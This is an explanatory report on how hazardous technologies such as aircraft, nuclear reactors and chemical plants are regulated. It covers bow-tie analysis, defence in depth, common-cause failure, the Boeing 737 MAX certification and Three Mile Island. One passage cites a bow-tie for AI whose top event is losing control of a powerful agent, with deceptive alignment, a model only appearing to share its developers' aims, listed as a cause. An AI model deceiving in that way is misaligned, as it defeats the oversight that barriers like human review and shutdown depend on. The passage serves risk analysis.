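# How high-risk technologies are regulated to prevent accidents and limit harm

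## What does it mean to regulate a technology for accidents?

Safety regulation of high-risk technologies is the set of binding rules governments use to try to prevent accidents in aircraft, nuclear and chemical plants, and offshore platforms, and to limit the harm when accidents happen. The rules are of three kinds. Equipment rules set what a valve, an engine or a reactor vessel must withstand before anyone may use it. Operating rules set who may run the system, what procedures they must follow, and how they must maintain it. Response rules set what the operator and the authorities must do once an accident has begun, and how they learn from it afterwards.

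Researchers and lawmakers now look to the same tools for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Because that level rises as the technology advances, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or training compute. The use of these tools for AI is at an early stage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk management standards address narrower systems and predate frontier models.

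### Hazard, risk and the bow-tie

A hazard is something able to cause harm, such as pressurised gas, a tank of petrol, or a model able to attack computer systems. Risk is a different quantity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A full petrol tank is the same hazard at a depot with good alarms and at a depot with none, but the risk differs. (As Ziosi and colleagues note, the general management standard ISO 31000 uses the word more broadly, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, gains included. For accidents the narrower sense is the useful one.)

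The distinction matters for AI because developers mostly measure hazards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that a model's score on a test of dangerous capability is an input to a risk estimate. To estimate the risk, an analyst also needs to know who might use the model, against what target, and how likely they are to succeed.

Engineers often draw the path from hazard to harm as a bow-tie. At a fuel depot, for example, the hazard might be petrol in a storage tank. The accident, an overflow of the tank, goes in the middle of the diagram. Possible causes, such as a stuck level gauge, a delivery routed to the wrong tank, or an operator who fails to stop the delivery in time, go on the left. Possible consequences, such as a fire, a vapour explosion and polluted groundwater, go on the right. Barriers between the causes and the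 accident, such as a high-level alarm, are prevention because they make the accident less likely. Barriers between the accident and its consequences, such as a wall around the tank or an evacuation plan, are mitigation because they reduce the harm once the accident has begun.

Analysts choose which event to put in the middle of a bowtie diagram. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *The bowtie model for assessing risk* defines this "top event" as the release of a hazard or the loss of control over it, which can come well before anyone gets hurt. In *Bow tie methodology description of examples*, a UK government document on military flying, the top event for crashes into terrain is an unintended loss of authorised separation from the ground or an obstacle. The aircraft is still flying at that point, so the barriers on the right of the diagram can still prevent a crash.

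Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for AI whose top event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision. One cause they list is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Their preventive barriers include limits on computing power and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. To limit harm after the event, they list human oversight, prepared incident response and an internationally coordinated shutdown. They offer the diagram as an illustration of the method and assign no probabilities.

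### Defence in depth

No single barrier is reliable enough for a serious hazard, so designers use several independent layers of protection to keep one failure from leading to serious harm. This principle is called defence in depth, and nuclear engineers have developed it most fully. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by expert advisers to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of protection. If one level fails, the next takes over.

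| Level | Aim | Main means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Control and protection systems, surveillance, periodic tests |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe | Built-in safety systems and accident procedures |
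| 4 | Stop a severe accident from growing and limit releases | Accident management, such as cooling with any available fresh water or venting through filters |
| 5 | Protect people from a large release of radioactive material | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls |

The first four levels exist largely to protect a series of physical barriers around the radioactive material. In a water-cooled reactor, these barriers are the fuel, its metal cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment.

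Prevention comes first because operators know well how a plant behaves in its normal state. Once the plant has left that state, equipment generally performs worse and the measures taken are less predictable. The report also rules out running the plant with one layer of protection missing on the grounds that the others are in place.

Accidents partly shaped the list of levels. Early versions had three, ending with the built-in safety systems. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew attention to human error and to accidents worse than the designers had planned for, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 drew attention to safety culture and off-site emergency planning. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels, and the advisory group has published an addendum that applies the principle to small modular reactors.

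### What barriers are worth, and when they fail together

Defence in depth depends mostly on its layers being independent, and a short calculation shows how much. Companies that handle dangerous substances use this calculation and call it layer of protection analysis. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes the method as a group of paths through a bow-tie diagram, with a frequency or probability attached to each element.

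Take one path at the petrol depot, with illustrative numbers. Once in 10 years somebody routes a delivery to a tank that is already full. Three barriers stand between that mistake and an overflow:

- An alarm sounds and the operator closes the inlet valve. This fails 1 time in 10.
- A separate sensor closes the valve automatically. This fails 1 time in 100.
- Staff at the far end of the pipeline notice the excess and stop the pump. This fails 1 time in 10.

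If the barriers are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year

That is one overflow in 100,000 years. Nobody could measure that rate by watching the tank, but engineers can test each barrier, and a few dozen tests are enough to detect a failure rate of 1 in 10. The IAEA report likewise argues that in a reactor with several independent levels of protection, each component needs to be only moderately reliable, and that such components fail often enough for their failure rates to be observed.

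The alarm and the automatic shut-off both depend on the valve, and if it sticks, both are useless. Suppose this shared weakness makes them fail together 1 time in 200, rather than the 1 in 1,000 expected if their failures were independent. The calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1, or one overflow in 20,000 years, which is five times the original rate. Yet the alarm still fails 1 time in 10 and the shut-off 1 time in 100, so separate test records would not reveal the problem. In the worst case, where the shut-off fails only when the alarm has also failed, the accident rate is ten times the original.

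This is common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several layers of protection at once. A shared valve is a mild case. The IAEA report singles out fire, flooding and earthquakes because each can start an accident and at the same time disable the means of coping with it.

A fivefold difference in the estimated frequency of an accident can change what the law requires. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) provided guidance in response. Under its risk matrix, a scenario that would kill one person is "broadly acceptable" if its frequency is below 1 in 100,000 a year. Above that, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they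 are worth. If an overflow in the example would kill one person, the first estimate is exactly at the threshold and the corrected one is well above it.

Chambers and Pearson report that inconsistent handling of dependencies was among the common faults British regulators found in the analyses that fuel companies submitted after Buncefield. A company cannot, for example, count a gauge's alarm as a barrier on a path that starts with the failure of that gauge. Some of the inputs were also weak. Several studies assumed that operators err once in 1,000 times, which the regulator's specialists consider very low, and one engineer did not know where the company's error figures came from. The cautious approach in the guidance gives a control system no credit as a barrier when that system started the problem. The alternative allows credit for one such layer, up to a factor of ten, and only if the operator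 can demonstrate enough independence.

Designers have three main defences against failures with a common cause. Redundancy means spare copies, which help against random breakdowns but not against a flaw that every copy shares. Diversity means using different designs for the same job. Segregation means keeping equipment apart so that one fire cannot reach everything. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation assess all three. Where independent levels of defence are impossible, as with the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, the IAEA report relies on choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins of strength.

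For AI, the problem of safeguards failing together may be severe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that rises to 1 time in 10, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. The paper then compares seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) against seven conditions under which they might fail. The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training shared almost all of their weaknesses. The analysis is exploratory and doesn't use measured failure rates, but it is enough to show that the number of safeguards is a poor guide to safety.

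### Why firms need rules, and what kinds there are

A firm has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, but they are weaker than society's. Imagine a company worth $1 billion whose plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. The expected loss to society is $1 million a year. The company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. A safety system costing $300,000 a year therefore looks like a bad investment to its managers, even though it would be a bargain for everyone else. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, adds that insurance weakens the incentive further, that misconduct may earn a firm more than the eventual penalty costs it, and that firms may believe the accident will never happen. That belief is easy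 to sustain because most managers at such a plant will retire without having seen the accident.

Lawmakers therefore add several kinds of duty that apply before anything goes wrong. A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or action required. A goal-setting rule sets the required safety result and lets the operator decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires an organisation to find its own hazards, plan for them and follow the plan. Liability applies after harm has occurred and requires whoever caused it to pay for it.

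People use these labels loosely, especially "performance-based", which can mean quite different things. The National Academies instead classified rules by whether they require an action (means) or a result (ends), and by whether they address one link in the causal chain (micro) or the whole problem (macro). This gives four categories, each shown here with one real rule.

| | Means | Ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
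| Micro | US state laws that require people to wear seat belts | US federal vehicle standards on braking capability |
| Macro | The duty on operators of Britain's most hazardous chemical and fuel sites, under regulations of 1999 since replaced, to produce a safety report | The duty of US employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury |

Prescriptive rules, which are micro-means rules, are easy for an inspector to check. But they leave little room for better methods, and a firm can comply fully even when the danger lies in something the rules don't cover. Micro-ends rules let the firm choose its method, but somebody must measure the result, which can be expensive or unreliable.

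Management-based rules are macro-means. They suit hazards whose outcomes are hard to measure directly, and they may give managers a stronger sense of responsibility for safety. But the regulator needs enough expertise to judge whether a well-written plan is also sound. The National Academies also class "goal-based" and safety case regimes as macro-means, presumably because these regimes require the firm to analyse its own risks and argue from the results. In a safety case, a firm sets out step by step why it believes its system is safe enough for one particular use and setting, and gives the evidence for each step. A duty to achieve safety, with no prescribed analysis, belongs under macro-ends. So does liability, such as the financial consequences that the US Oil Pollution Act imposes for offshore spills. Macro-ends rules target the harm directly, but they are subject to all the weaknesses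 in a firm's incentives described above.

Rules for each of the three levers can fall into different cells. An equipment rule can name a type of valve or set a test that any valve must pass. Certification, a formal finding that a product, person or organisation meets a set standard, can be based on either kind of rule. An emergency rule can specify the number of lifeboats or a time limit for evacuating everyone.

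Regulators rarely rely on only one of the four types of regulation. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a later chapter of the same report, draws on pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway, and regulators in each country use all four. They usually combine rules that require management systems with narrower rules on particular dangers. The National Academies acknowledge, however, that the effect of regulation on catastrophic risk can be difficult to establish.

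## How do regulators set equipment standards and certify products?

An equipment standard protects people only if someone checks that products meet it. For the most dangerous products, regulators require this check before sale. Airliner approval is the most elaborate example.

### From drawings to passenger flights

In the United States, an airliner needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA): a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process for obtaining the first two into seven phases.

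The manufacturer starts by briefing the FAA on the proposed aircraft. The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. Most of these rules come from the published standards for large aeroplanes. If the design includes something those standards don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The FAA can also grant exemptions, or accept a different safety measure that works equally well.

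For each rule, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, such as a test, an analysis, an inspection or a simulation. The FAA must accept the method and decide what counts as a pass. One rule, for example, requires an aircraft's structure to withstand three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service without breaking. Manufacturers usually show this by bending a wing on a rig, and use calculations for the many load cases they don't test.

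Before the official tests, inspectors check that the prototype matches its drawings, so that the results apply to the design under review. The manufacturer carries out ground and flight tests, and the FAA authorises and oversees the flights that count towards approval. The manufacturer then certifies that the design meets the agreed rules, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

A type certificate does not ensure that the factory builds the aircraft correctly, so the FAA also audits the manufacturer's quality system and its control of suppliers. A company that holds a production certificate can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. The eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, defines an airworthiness certificate as confirmation that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and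 is in a condition for safe operation.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. The aircraft did not match its design, which was sound. The FAA limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and raised the cap to 42 in 2025 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

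Some faults appear only once an aircraft is in service. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify every aircraft of the type, or to fly it differently. Officials must judge how much action the risk warrants, and they can disagree. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that a bird strike on the 737 MAX can trigger an engine device that releases more than a quart of oil into the aircraft's air supply. The FAA board with the final say required the manufacturers to update the system but declined to change take-off procedures. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the board had not addressed every concern of the FAA's own accident investigators. The investigators thought the agency's method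 of assessing risk relied too heavily on human judgement.

### Why tests cannot prove very low failure rates

A wing can be tested on a rig to see whether it holds or breaks, but the requirement for systems such as flight controls is a probability. A failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such a strict limit is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

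No feasible test can confirm a rate that low. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If a unit fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, its chance of running *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*pn*). That chance drops below 5% when *pn* exceeds about 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such hours, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 per hour. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single unit.

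In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the wait is more than a million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten units. Using Bayesian statistics, Littlewood and Strigini found that, for an observer who starts with no other evidence, a period without failure gives only a 50% chance that the system will run as long again without failing.

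Testing is more useful for systems that act only when called on. To show that an emergency shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. That can be practical if each trial is quick and resembles a real emergency.

Using diverse designs doesn't solve the problem. Separate teams can write three programs for the same task and have the system follow the majority. If each program fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One likely reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer. Passing a test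 without failures doesn't rule out these shared failures either. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours on average, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

### What software standards check instead

Aviation authorities judge critical software mainly by how its developers made it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners excludes software faults.

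The main standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It sets objectives for planning, requirements, coding, reviews and tests. The more serious the possible failure, the more objectives the developer must meet. The standard contains no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

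| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour for the system | Software level | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight extra workload | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
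| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program releases the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, testers need one pair of cases that differ only in the wheel reading and another pair that differ only in the ground reading. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, the person who checks the work must be independent of the person who did it.

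All this makes careless work less likely, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has worked on all *n* earlier products, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it works on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far short of the near-certainty that a one-in-a-billion claim requires. Even that figure depends on the generous assumption that the new product resembles the old ones. Another weakness is that the grading depends on someone correctly judging the severity of a failure before the work starts.

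### Private certifiers in Europe

For many products other than aircraft, the European Union leaves the checking to manufacturers and private companies. EU law sets broad safety requirements, and authorities presume that a product meets them if it follows the matching technical standards. For lower-risk goods, including most toys, the manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For riskier ones, such as lifts and medical implants, it must hire a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has approved for the work. (The EU also uses this arrangement for some AI systems.)

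Manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fees, so a strict body risks losing clients. The PIP scandal also showed that a certifier can approve the paperwork and miss what the factory is doing.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 estimated that they were two to six times as likely to rupture as other makes,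 though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records only if they had evidence that something was wrong. An auditor could therefore follow the law and still miss a fraud of this kind. An EU regulation on medical devices, adopted the same year, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years and tests of product samples.

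### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a company sets up a unit of employees to make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing, for example, pays the employees in its unit, but they represent the FAA when they make these findings.

Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design better than outsiders do, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Delegation lets such a small staff concentrate on whatever is newest or most dangerous.

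That works only if the FAA knows which parts those are. On the 737 MAX, it did not.

The MAX updates an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Slides for a 2012 meeting with the FAA mentioned MCAS in two lines out of 482 slides, according to an inspector general's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented it as a minor modification that worked only at high speed. In 2016, the company extended MCAS to a wide range of speeds and allowed it to move the tail stabilizer more than four times as far. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the change to the FAA.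 By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but with the lower rating, Boeing could let MCAS act on the reading of one sensor, even though the aircraft carried two.

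In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the aircraft's two crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulatory system itself was flawed. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's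 Office of Inspector General, confirmed that both had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough.

Delegation made the gap harder to notice, because the people who understood the change worked for Boeing, which wanted the approval. But FAA engineers might still have missed the error if they had done all the work themselves, because they would have needed accurate information from Boeing.

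When the FAA recertified the MAX in 2020, it made the compliance findings itself instead of delegating them, HSToday reported. Later that year, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves each member of a company's delegated unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face penalties.

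The Act also required modern crew alerts on newly certified airliners. Congress later relaxed this requirement for the remaining MAX models, on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 and stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). Its approval of the MAX 10 in October triggered the new safety requirements for the rest of the fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

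The FAA continued to delegate work to Boeing, renewing the company's authorisation for three years in May 2025. The agency had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. An inspector general's audit, *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), found that the FAA had no criteria for returning delegated authority. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, production quality findings were comparable whichever of them had issued the certificates, and Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

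The alternating weeks allowed a useful comparison only of whether finished aircraft match the approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design, so this comparison would not have exposed it. Doubts about independence also remain because the 2024 audit found that some FAA managers did not know about open investigations into undue pressure on Boeing staff. In June 2026, the inspector general's site still listed as open the 2021 recommendation to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft models.

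### Products that change after approval

An airliner's design changes slowly, but developers can update software every month. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that running the corrected version for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident it hasn't. Strictly speaking, each update resets the *n* in 3/*n* to zero. The problem is worse for AI systems that developers retrain on new data, because retraining can change results that nobody meant to change.

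A manufacturer normally needs a new marketing submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review some future changes with the original application, under a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

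According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The first part might state that the company will retrain the software on images from two new makes of scanner. The second would specify the data, require the test images to be kept separate from the training images, and set the detection and false-alarm rates that the new version must reach. The third would assess, among other things, whether improving results on the new scanners could worsen them on the old ones. If the new version misses its targets, the company cannot release it under the plan.

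Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary process. If the company wanted its stroke software to look for tumours as well, it would need a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The arrangement suits a device with one task and a measurable error rate, because the company can describe a change in advance and choose a test that would reveal most of the harm it could cause. The FDA approves the test, but the manufacturer runs it and decides whether the new version has passed.

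## How do rules govern the way a hazardous system is run?

Certification shows that equipment met a standard when someone checked it. The people who run it must still maintain it, keep it within its limits and notice when it fails. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned a small fault into a partial meltdown, even though the emergency cooling system had started as designed.

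### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a pump in the plant's water supply stopped and the reactor shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so the pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower it, then failed to close, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators thought it meant the valve was closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

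Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to watch the level in the pressurizer, a tank that uses a cushion of steam to control the pressure, and never to let it fill with water. Steam from water boiling in the reactor was pushing the level up, but the operators thought it was rising because the system had too much water. The control room displayed pressure and temperature but gave no direct warning that the combination meant water was boiling. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

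Much of the reactor core was soon above the water and overheating. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps, even with the valve stuck open. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the commission expected what escaped to have a negligible effect on people's physical health.

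The commission did not accept "operator error" as a full explanation. The operators had received too little training for serious accidents. The procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which happens so fast that only automatic equipment can respond. Small leaks develop slowly and leave more decisions to people. A government study had already shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely and could do as much damage.

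The same kind of valve had stuck open before, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

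Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. According to the President's Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had known about many of the underlying deficiencies but had not considered most of them important.

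### Operating limits and licensed crews

The licence for an American power reactor includes technical specifications, a binding set of operating limits. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires safety limits on certain variables to protect the barriers around the radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart it without the NRC's permission. The specifications also list equipment that must work. If any of it fails, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a permitted remedy, often a repair within a fixed time.

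The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a model set of specifications for one common reactor design, limits how long a reactor can run with a failed pump. The crew has seven days to repair it. If they miss that deadline, they must stop the nuclear reaction within 6 hours of it and cool the reactor to 200°F or less within 36 hours of it. If a second pump fails during the seven days, they can't use the remaining time unless they quickly repair one of the two.

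The deadline limits how long a plant runs at higher risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant needs emergency cooling once in 10 years and each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed. Cooling would fail once in 100,000 years with two independent pumps, but once in 1,000 years with only one. A week with one pump therefore carries about as much risk as two years with both. Some plants may use a risk model to calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, but they must recalculate it whenever the plant's condition changes.

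The model specifications also cover relief valves, the type of valve that stuck at Three Mile Island. If one fails and the crew cannot work it by hand, they must close its backup valve within an hour.

Only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may work a reactor's controls. Candidates take a written examination and a practical test that includes a simulator. Once licensed, they take a practical test every year and a written examination every two years.

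Three Mile Island also changed emergency procedures. The old ones were organised by event, so a crew had to identify the accident before choosing instructions, and a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong procedure. American plants added procedures organised by symptom, in which the crew checks a few vital functions in order of priority: whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the core is being cooled, and whether heat is leaving the system. The crew restores whichever function is failing, even if they do not yet know why, though they still need working instruments to detect the failure. Before reducing emergency cooling, they must check both the level in the pressurizer and that the coolant is safely below its boiling point.

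In March 2026, the NRC completed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that it describes as suitable for any type of reactor. The rules, as published in the eCFR, keep the duty to shut down or follow a permitted remedy. In July, the NRC proposed a much wider overhaul of its older rules (NRC, 2026). Its chairman said the overhaul would remove "unnecessary conservatism".

### Inspection by other operators

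The commission urged the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. One of its jobs is to collect reports of events at each plant and send the lessons to the others, which nobody did after Davis-Besse.

INPO also evaluates each plant about every two years. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, watch the crew at work and compare its performance with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. A low rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers. It also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets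 premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership.

Utilities had strong reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident at any plant could have led to stricter rules or public demands for closure at every plant. Federal law also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damages from an accident exceed the insurance held by the owner of the plant where it happened. Most utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so they could help another plant without losing customers to it, whereas firms that compete directly have less reason to share what they know.

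Peer pressure does not always correct safety problems. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the decisive step was the NRC's 1987 order to shut the plant down, after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. Neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped the corrosion, which had gone on for years.

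### Management rules for chemical plants

Chemical plants are too varied for one set of operating limits, so in 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a management-based rule, the Process Safety Management standard. It applies to processes that hold more than a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets out the standard's 14 elements.

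| Element | What the employer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Employee participation | Consult workers on the hazard analysis and the rest of the system |
| Process safety information | Record the chemicals' hazards, safe limits and equipment design |
| Process hazard analysis | Identify what could go wrong and how to control it |
| Operating procedures | Write instructions for each phase, including emergency shutdown |
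| Training | Train operators, with refreshers at least every three years |
| Contractors | Check their safety performance and tell them about the hazards |
| Pre-startup safety review | Confirm that a new or modified plant is ready before chemicals go in |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair critical equipment |
| Hot work permits | Authorise welding and similar work in writing |
| Management of change | Review the safety effects of a change before making it |
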